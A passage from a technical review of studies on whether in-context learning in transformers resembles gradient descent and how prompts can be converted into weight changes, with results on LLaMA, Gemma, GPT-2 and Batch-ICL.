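2. It computes the cross-entropy loss of each layer's prediction against the actual next token.
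3. It updates each layer's weights to lower that layer's own loss, and treats the layer's inputs as constants, so no gradient passes from one layer to another.

Predictions from intermediate layers are a reasonable target because earlier work on stopping models before their final layer found that these predictions are often good enough to use. The procedure would still be hard for a forward pass to carry out because it requires differentiating through the softmax. Deutch and colleagues admit that a single attention layer couldn't plausibly compute that derivative. They kept it to stay close to ordinary fine-tuning.

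Layer-causal descent came closer to in-context learning than ordinary fine-tuning did on both corrected measures, as the last row of the table shows. AGNews was the exception, with ordinary fine-tuning closer on both. For attention outputs, layer-causal descent was closer in nearly every layer. For attention scores, it was closer in most of the lower half of the model, but ordinary fine-tuning was closer in layers 12 to 17.

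I don't think these gains show that the constraint was what was missing. The variant produces much larger gradients than ordinary fine-tuning, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that the size of the updates raised the scores. They also reused the learning rates from the original experiments without tuning them for the variant. The variant's updates hardly resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, so its success wouldn't support the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning in the usual sense.

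The scores are low even for the better variant, whose similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees. Better learning rates might help, or perhaps only some layers do anything like gradient descent. But there is reason to expect low scores anyway, because even in a single linear head, fine-tuning the value matrix adds a term that changes with every test input, whereas the demonstrations add one fixed matrix. A prompt also has effects that training on the same demonstrations would not reproduce in the same way, such as letting the model copy earlier labels from the context.

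### Comparing the answers of LLaMA-7B

Two procedures could work differently inside and still give the same answers, so Shen and colleagues compared outputs. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE (also a test of whether one sentence follows from another). They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes, computing the loss only on the label and using the same four learning rates as in their test of order.

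To test the weaker claim, they also fine-tuned small parts of the model. Nobody knows where in LLaMA an implicit model would be, and there are too many subsets of the weights to try them all, so they used the regression studies to decide which weights to fine-tune. In those studies, the hand-built gradient step keeps its starting weights in the value matrix, and probes had found the solution in the upper layers. They therefore fine-tuned the value matrix of one of the last four layers and, for comparison, that of one middle layer.

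They used three measures:

- Accuracy counts an answer as right only if the correct label is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. Dai and colleagues had let the model choose among the labels only.
- Token overlap is the share of the ten most likely next tokens that two models have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity also takes the probabilities into account. It is the cosine similarity between the two models' probabilities for the tokens they share, divided by $\sqrt{10 - m}$, where $m$ is the number of shared tokens. When all ten match, the divisor is 1.

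As a baseline for the two measures of overlap, they compared in-context learning with itself, using prompts that contained the same demonstrations in different orders. The results from these prompts agreed with each other much better than any fine-tuned model agreed with the prompted one. In-context learning was also more accurate than fine-tuning on most datasets, and it improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew. The gap looked similar in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA-7B.

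With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on each dataset. Shen and colleagues don't count this as equivalence, because the matching version varied by dataset and the next-token distributions still differed.

Fine-tuning caught up only with much more data. The table shows its accuracy with 8 and with 512 demonstrations.

| | 8 demonstrations | 512 demonstrations |
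|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues describe the results with 512 examples as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer, and conclude that a prompted model doesn't simply use its demonstrations as training data. They think it probably recognises the task and uses what it learned about it in pretraining.

These results count against the strong claim, but the experiment had several weaknesses as a test of gradient descent in general. It used two hundred passes at a few learning rates, which is a poor match for a single reading of the prompt and invites overfitting. Shen and colleagues themselves attribute the poor accuracy to overfitting.

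They also compared fine-tuned models with each other, for example one after 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001 with one after 200 passes at 0.00001. Apart from early checkpoints, which had barely changed, most pairs had low overlap too. This weakens the argument, because if two runs of gradient descent differ that much, we should expect a prompted model to have low overlap with any particular run even if it ran gradient descent at some unknown setting.

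Both overlap measures also depend heavily on tokens that hardly affect the answer. Suppose two models each give "Positive" a probability of 95% and have none of their other nine candidate tokens in common. They would give the same answer, yet their token overlap is 0.1 and their overlap cosine similarity is 0.33.

The tests of the weaker claim have the most serious limitation, because they fine-tune a value matrix on the loss of the whole language model, with a gradient that passes through all later layers. If LLaMA did contain a small implicit model in the value matrix of some layer, a gradient step on it would follow the small model's own loss instead. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning one value matrix doesn't reproduce in-context learning, but not whether the activations contain a learner of the kind found in regression-trained transformers. Shen and colleagues' argument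 from the order of the demonstrations doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't apply to online gradient descent, as Deutch and colleagues also point out.

### Models from 2024 and later

No one appears to have repeated Dai and colleagues' four measures, or the corrected versions with untrained controls, on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is in *IA2*, by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had worked on the LLaMA-7B study. They used open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families with 1 to 4 billion weights. For 100 test inputs, they recorded the attention outputs at the answer, once with demonstrations in the prompt and once without them, after fine-tuning the model on the same demonstrations. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but dissimilar in the middle ones, where the researchers expect a model to process the demonstrations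 as a whole.

Like Dai and colleagues' measure of attention to the test input, this measure compares the outputs themselves. That should inflate the similarity, since the prompted and fine-tuned models start from the same weights, so low values are a sign of a real difference. But without the zero-shot model for comparison, we can't tell whether fine-tuning moved the outputs towards those of the prompted model.

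The two procedures differ less clearly in accuracy here than they did in the GPT models. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with four training examples for fine-tuning. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Task | Accuracy, in context | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Calibration error, in context | Calibration error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
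| SST2 | 85.4% | 65.2% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Financial sentiment | 63.6% | 67.4% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| AGNews | 30.0% | 27.9% | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 87.7% | 88.3% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| True-or-false questions that need several steps | 66.0% | 52.4% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 70.9% | | |

Fine-tuning matched or beat prompting on two of the six tasks. Mishra and colleagues measured confidence on five of the tasks, and on four of those it was much less reliable with fine-tuning than with prompting. Methods with similar accuracy can therefore behave quite differently.

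They also trained the models' weights to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes, and compared the resulting changes with those of ordinary fine-tuning. The two sets of changes were almost orthogonal, though they should have overlapped if prompting amounted to fine-tuning. However, each change was limited to eight directions in a space of a thousand or more, where two unrelated changes would also be almost orthogonal. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two ordinary fine-tuning runs overlap.

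The comparison shares some limits with the LLaMA-7B study. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned until the loss converged, in up to 50 passes, and their adapters changed the query, key and output matrices but not the value matrix. Dai and colleagues' version of fine-tuning, which updates the keys and values in one pass, remains untested on these models.

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested something closer to the weaker claim. They compared the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with those of two simple classifiers given the same labelled examples. One was logistic regression, a linear classifier that learns by lowering a loss. The other was a nearest-neighbour vote, which labels a test input by a vote among the examples most similar to it. Both classifiers used sentence embeddings from a separate model. Narnoli and Surdeanu chose up to 30 examples for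 each test input by similarity. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level.

With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the nearest-neighbour vote was 0.87 on AGNews, 0.44 on SST-2 and 0.09 on a dataset for detecting machine-written text. On average, the language models agreed slightly more with the vote than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention behaves more like nearest neighbours than like gradient descent.

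But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because a vote can itself be a gradient step. In Dragutinović and colleagues' derivation, one gradient step from zero weights adds up the similarities between the test input and each class's examples, which is a nearest-neighbour vote weighted by similarity. Narnoli and Surdeanu tried this weighted vote, and it performed almost identically to the plain vote they used for the comparison. A language model that took a single gradient step like this would therefore agree with the vote more than with a fully trained logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu also note that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might fit the language models better.

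They also found that agreement was higher on datasets where the examples were more relevant to the test input. With 20 examples, the correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.80, though it comes from six datasets and, as they say, doesn't establish a cause. Where the examples were less relevant, the language models often did much better than either classifier. On SST-2 with ten examples, the vote and logistic regression reached 72% and 73%, while the three language models reached between 90% and 93%. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with one example and 92% with thirty, so it can't have learned much about sentiment from the extra examples, by gradient descent or any other method.

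## Can demonstrations be converted into stored weight changes?

A linear-attention head gives the same output whether it attends to the demonstrations or has the implicit update matrix added to its weights. An engineer could therefore compute that matrix once, store it in the model and delete the demonstrations from the prompt. The model would keep their effect without reprocessing them for each test input. This conversion is exact for models built on linear attention. For softmax models, an exact conversion holds for only one token at a time, and reusable conversions are approximate.

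### Storing the matrix in linear attention

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, first tried to fit the demonstrations into a linear-attention layer's existing weights. This fails because $W_K$ and $W_V$ only multiply tokens that are in the prompt. Once the demonstrations are removed, the layer's matrix, $\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j$, quadruples when the test input's tokens double and is zero when they are zero. The demonstrations contribute a constant matrix, which no choice of $W_K$ and $W_V$ can add to this sum.

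Chen and colleagues therefore gave each head a new parameter, a matrix $B$ that it adds to the sum. The output for a query vector $q$ becomes

$$\Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j + B\Big)\, q .$$

Setting $B = \sum_i v'_i \otimes k'_i$, the sum over the demonstration tokens, reproduces their effect for every $q$.

A deep model needs one such matrix per head in every layer, and the matrices have to work for all test inputs. The causal mask makes this possible, because it keeps the demonstrations' vectors the same whatever text follows. The test tokens leave the first layer exactly as they would have with the demonstrations present, so they also enter the second layer unchanged, and so on up the stack. The algorithm takes one pass over the demonstrations and computes no gradients:

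1. Run the demonstrations through the model.
2. At each attention layer, compute their keys and values and add the outer products to $B$.
3. Pass the demonstration tokens on to the next layer. Feed-forward networks and normalization treat each token separately, so they need no change.
4. Save the matrices and delete the demonstrations.

Deleting the demonstrations moves the test input towards the start of the text, which could change its attention scores. Chen and colleagues assume a relative position code and work out the case of RoPE, which rotates each key and query vector by an angle proportional to its position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on their positions only through the distance between them. To preserve these distances, the algorithm rotates each stored key back by $M$ positions, where $M$ is the number of demonstration tokens. If $M$ is 20, a key from position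 3 moves to position −17, and a test token from position 25 moves to position 5, so they are still 22 positions apart. Models that add a code for the absolute position to each token need an extra correction after the input layer.

The faster version of linear attention introduced by Katharopoulos and colleagues has a denominator, $\phi(q) \cdot \sum_j \phi(k_j)$. This is also a sum over tokens, so the algorithm stores the demonstrations' share, $\sum_i \phi(k'_i)$, as a second term. Softmax attention can't be handled this way because its kernel has no finite-dimensional $\phi$.

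The stored terms add about 1% to the model's parameters. With 64-entry keys and values, the matrix for one head has 4,096 numbers, while the keys and values take 128 numbers per token, so the matrix is smaller once the demonstrations exceed 32 tokens. Saving the keys and values is the natural baseline for all the methods in this section because it is exact for softmax attention too, but the storage and the work for every new token grow with the length of the prompt.

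Whether to call the result a weight change is partly a matter of terminology. A linear-attention model can run as a recurrent network whose state is the running sum of outer products, and Chen and colleagues note that their conversion amounts to starting this state at its value after the demonstrations instead of at zero. Deleting the stored matrix $B$ restores the original model. More demonstrations can be added later, but they have to be run through the model with the earlier matrices in place, because in a single prompt the new demonstrations would attend to the earlier ones.

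Chen and colleagues confirmed that the conversion is exact up to rounding. On random prompts, the converted model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) differed from the prompted model's by a relative error of at most 0.0000043. They also trained a 12-layer linear-attention model on sequences of letters in which each of five trigger letters is always followed by the same partner. The partners change from sequence to sequence, so the model can only learn them from its context. It predicted the partners with 99.95% accuracy when the prompt showed them. Without this part of the prompt, its accuracy was 2.23%, close to a random guess among 52 letters. Adding the stored matrices in its place restored the accuracy to 99.95%.

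The result for an ordinary softmax model is much weaker. Chen and colleagues approximated the demonstrations' share of the softmax in GPT-2 with Performer's random features, which Ren and Liu also used, and left the test input's own attention unchanged. Deleting the prompt changed GPT-2's logits by 16.56%, and after the conversion they were still off by 9.17%, so the stored terms closed less than half of the gap. The sample texts look better. With the sentence "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington." in its prompt, GPT-2 continued "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft. Without the sentence, the converted model also gave Microsoft, while the unconverted model gave a cryptocurrency exchange. But Chen and colleagues concede that the approximate version may not be good enough for real use and suggest it as a starting point for fine-tuning.

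### An exact patch for one token

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep the softmax and analyze the feed-forward network that follows attention. This network first multiplies the vector it receives from attention by a weight matrix $W$. A change in that vector can be replaced by an equivalent change in $W$, regardless of how attention produced the vector.

Let $a$ be the vector that reaches the feed-forward network for some token without the demonstrations, and $a_C$ the vector that reaches it with them. We want a patch $\Delta W$ that makes the network compute the same product from $a$ as it would from $a_C$:

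$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\, a = W(a_C - a).$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a) \otimes a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

The outer product maps $a$ to $W(a_C - a)$ times $a \cdot a$, and dividing by $a \cdot a$ leaves $W(a_C - a)$. The patch has rank one and does not affect vectors orthogonal to $a$. The residual connection also carries the attention output around the network, so the missing difference $a_C - a$ must be added back at the end. Dherin and colleagues add it to the network's output bias, a constant vector added in the network's last step. They prove that the same construction works layer by layer in a deep model, as long as $a$ is never zero.

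The regression example shows why the patch is specific to one token. Suppose the residual connection adds the linear head's output to the test token's empty answer slot, and $W$ is the identity matrix. For the test input (1,2), $a$ is (1,2,0) and $a_C$ is (1,2,2.2). The patch is zero except for its bottom row, (0.44, 0.88, 0), which gives 2.2 when applied to $a$. For the test input (1,0), the prompted head outputs 1, but this patch gives 0.44. For (2,−1), which is orthogonal to (1,2), the patch gives 0 instead of 1.4.

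The formula has a practical problem. It contains $a_C$, and the only way to get $a_C$ is to run attention on this token with the demonstrations in the prompt. Computing the patch therefore requires the same work that the patch was supposed to save.

Could a different matrix serve every token? It would have to turn $a$ into $W(a_C - a)$ for all of them, so the effect of the demonstrations would have to be a linear function of $a$. In the example it is. The bottom row (1, 0.6, 0) gives 2.2, 1 and 1.4 for the three test inputs, and it is the implicit update once more. This works because the attention is linear and because the residual connection leaves the test input readable in $a$. For linear attention in general, Dherin and colleagues show that the patch is a product,

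$$\Delta W = W\, \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}\, \frac{q \otimes a}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

in which only the last factor depends on the token. That factor converts $a$ back into the query vector $q$. Under softmax, the effect of the demonstrations isn't linear in the query vector either, so in general no single matrix is exact.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as gradient descent. Each token added to the prompt changes the patch slightly, and each change is a gradient step on a loss that is linear in the weights. They concede that any sequence of added matrices can be written this way, a weakness the inner-product loss shares. The construction also holds for untrained weights and for prompts without any task. Their result that the patches add up to a gradient step on squared error covers only linear attention with weights chosen by hand, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

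Dherin and colleagues ran their experiments on transformers trained on linear regression. In a ten-layer model, the patched network without demonstrations matched the prompted one to about 0.000001 in each layer's output. They then fine-tuned a model's feed-forward weights on the same examples. Fine-tuning and the patches reduced test error similarly and changed the weights in similar directions. This is better evidence of learning than the algebra. But we would expect a model trained on regression prompts to behave like a regression algorithm, and an untrained control like Deutch and colleagues' would show how much of the agreement came from training. In a third experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size. With attention, the changes to the patch shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, but with the recurrent layer they stayed erratic. They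 offer this as a reason older recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

### Patches for current architectures

Recent language models have dropped the output bias that this construction relies on. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives substitutes for the bias. Google's open Gemma models normalize the vector before the feed-forward network, multiply it by two separate matrices, and combine the results entry by entry. Both matrices get the rank-one patch from above, with the normalized vectors in place of $a$ and $a_C$. The difference $a_C - a$ goes into a vector of scales that multiplies the network's normalized output. In Llama and Falcon models, the difference goes into the network's last weight matrix through another rank-one patch. The construction fails if the network ends in a normalization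 with fixed scales, because this limits the length of the network's output, which then can't make up for a large change in the attention output.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested the patches on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and on Falcon-7B, using short writing tasks such as a weather forecast for Mars by an annoyed robot. They recomputed the patches for each new token and checked whether the patched model, without the context, chose the same token as the original model with it. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched Gemma models always did. With bfloat16, a less precise format, agreement could fall to 87.5%, because the update to the scales divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version, which puts most of the change into a weight matrix, restored agreement to 100%. Falcon doesn't need that division, and its patched version matched the original on every token in both formats.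 The method also worked when the context included an image.

These prompts were instructions rather than demonstrations, but the algebra is the same for both. Goldwaser and colleagues say that being able to rewrite a context as weight changes doesn't imply that the transformer runs a learning algorithm. They present the patches as a way to analyse a model, not to run one.

### One patch for many test inputs

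To get a patch that can stay in the model, one can give up exactness and look for the matrix that comes closest on a sample of tokens. Dherin and colleagues call this a "thought patch", and Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed it for language models. For each sample token $i$, they compute $a_i$ and the change that the prompt makes, $\delta_i = a_{C,i} - a_i$. The patch is the matrix $M$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert M a_i - W\delta_i \rVert^2$:

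$$M = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i \otimes a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i \otimes a_i\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is ordinary least squares, with attention outputs as the inputs and their changes as the targets. For the part that bypasses the feed-forward network, the best single vector is the average of the $\delta_i$. Others had already found by experiment that adding such an average difference steers a model's behaviour, and Mazzawi and colleagues see their result as explaining why this works.

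In the regression example, two test inputs, (1,2) and (1,0), are enough to recover the implicit update. Their outputs are 2.2 and 1, so least squares gives the row (1, 0.6), which is right for every other input. The row's third entry is undetermined because the answer slot is zero in both tokens, but the smallest solution sets it to zero. With a softmax head, the fitted row can be wrong for other inputs. If the test token doesn't attend to itself, the head outputs 2.88 and 2.5 for the same two inputs, and the fitted row is (2.5, 0.19). For the input (1,6), this row predicts 3.64, but the head outputs 3.00 because it can't exceed the largest answer in the prompt. The patch's accuracy therefore depends on how representative its sample is.

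Dherin and colleagues saw the same dependence in a one-layer transformer trained on regression. They fitted patches to between 1 and 100 test inputs. With few inputs, the patch overfitted. As the number grew, its error on 100 new inputs approached its error on the fitted inputs.

Mazzawi and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights. They went through the layers in order, and at each one compared the original model, which had the instruction in its prompt, with the patched model, which didn't. They then updated the layer's weights by adding the least-squares solution, sometimes scaled down by a learning rate. Five or ten examples were enough for most tasks. The table gives scores in percent.

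| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three one-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented dictionary, 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| The same, 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning to the reference, and the arithmetic result is the best of ten steps on 20 test examples, so both somewhat overstate performance. In another task, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch cut the share of toxic outputs from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the instruction (6.7%), but its rewrites were less faithful, with a similarity score of 62.2 against 68.1 for the instruction.

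Most of these tasks only require the model to use a skill it already has. The dictionary task comes closest to learning from demonstrations, since the model can only get the invented pairs from the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues also tested the patched model on this task with reworded questions. With one or two entries it still answered perfectly, but rewording lowered its accuracy from 99% to 79.1% with 8 entries and from 91% to 42.7% with 32. They attribute this to overfitting and hope that a better-tuned penalty on the size of the patch will help. The texts used to fit the patch contain both the questions and the answers, so estimating the patch is a form of training in which the prompted model supplies the targets. Mishra and colleagues similarly train weights to reproduce a prompt's activations, but they use gradient descent.

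*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) does the reverse, replacing a weight update with a change to the model's hidden vectors that is the same at every token position. The replacement was nearly as accurate, so the weight update's ability to treat different tokens differently can't have mattered much on those tasks. That ability does matter for the dictionary with 32 entries, because each question needs a different answer.

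### Averaging single demonstrations

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, used implicit updates to solve a different problem, the sensitivity of language models to the order of the demonstrations. They put this sensitivity down to the causal mask, whose effect they compare to training on one example at a time. Their remedy is to process the demonstrations separately and average the results, as a batch gradient step does:

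1. For each of the $N$ demonstrations, run the model on a prompt that contains only this demonstration and the test input.
2. At one chosen layer, take the vector at the last token from each run and average the $N$ vectors.
3. Run the model on the test input alone, put the average in place of its own vector at that layer, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The average can't depend on the order of the demonstrations. It is only roughly the average of the implicit updates, because the test input's tokens differ slightly from run to run. The method also loses most of the comparison between demonstrations. In the regression example, a softmax head that doesn't attend to the test token returns 2 given only the first demonstration and 3 given only the second, so the average is 2.5 for every test input. Given both, it returns 2.88 for (1,2), because (1,1) is the better match. In a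 language model, attention is split between the demonstration and the test input's tokens, so a more similar demonstration can still have more influence.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two Llama 2 models with four demonstrations, averaged over ten random draws. QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same.

| Task | 7B, standard prompt | 7B, Batch-ICL | 13B, standard prompt | 13B, Batch-ICL |
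|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| RTE | 53.0 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| AGNews | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| MRPC | 40.5 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |

Batch-ICL did better in all ten comparisons, and its results usually varied less between draws. But the baseline was low, and the smaller model is close to guessing on SST-2. Dai and colleagues' much smaller GPT model did far better on that task when it had more demonstrations and could choose only among the labels. On English-to-French translation, Batch-ICL scored slightly below the standard prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tried every order of two to five demonstrations on SST-2, Batch-ICL beat between 60% and 90% of the orders, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. An earlier method that searches for a good order beat Batch-ICL on one of the five tasks with the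 smaller model and three of the five with the larger one.

They also repeated the averaging at successive layers so that the demonstrations could influence each other. On SST-2, this raised the smaller model's accuracy from 58.8% to 67.8% after ten rounds. The figures from these tests are upper limits, because they picked the best layer separately for each test input, which requires knowing the right answer. In the ordinary version, they chose one layer per model and task using 300 labelled examples, far more than the four in the prompt.

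The gains are weak evidence for implicit gradient descent, because averaging several noisy outputs tends to help regardless of what produced them. A model that only recognises the task from each demonstration would also benefit.

Batch-ICL takes less compute than a standard prompt, but the saving is smaller than Zhang and colleagues estimate. If every input and label has length $T$, and attention compute grows with the square of the text length, a standard prompt with $N$ demonstrations takes $(2N+1)^2T^2$ units. They estimate $10T^2$ for Batch-ICL, which counts the $N$ separate runs as one. Counting every run gives $(9N+1)T^2$, so with four demonstrations Batch-ICL takes $37T^2$ units and a standard prompt takes $81T^2$. In their measurements on AGNews, the time fell from 697 to 513 seconds. Because the runs are separate, the demonstrations together can also exceed the context window. The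 larger model is limited to 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy on AGNews rose to 39.1% with 70 demonstrations, which total about 5,400 tokens.

### Comparing the methods

Batch-ICL includes the test input in every run, so nothing remains in the model afterwards. The other methods differ mainly in how many test inputs one conversion covers.

| Method | Exact? | What it stores | Cost | Test inputs covered | Loss of accuracy |
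|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved keys and values | Yes | Two vectors per token, head and layer | One pass, then attention to all demonstrations | All | None |
| Added matrices, linear attention | Yes | About 1% more parameters | One pass | All | None |
| Added matrices, GPT-2 | No | Added matrices and denominator terms | One pass | All | Logits off by 9.17% |
| Rank-one patch | Yes | Nothing reusable | A prompted pass and new patches for every token | One token | None with enough precision |
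| Token-independent patch | No | Changes to existing weights | Passes with and without the prompt on sample texts, then least squares | Those like the sample | 0 to 31 points, more on reworded questions |
| Batch-ICL | No | Nothing | $N+1$ runs per test input | One | Gains in classification, slight loss in translation |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each row comes from different models and tasks. For a softmax model answering many questions about the same demonstrations, saving the keys and values is the safest choice, since it loses nothing and needs no sample texts. A token-independent patch is more useful for long prompts, because it adds no work per token and leaves the whole context window free. The dictionary results suggest that such a patch suits a general instruction better than a list of facts.
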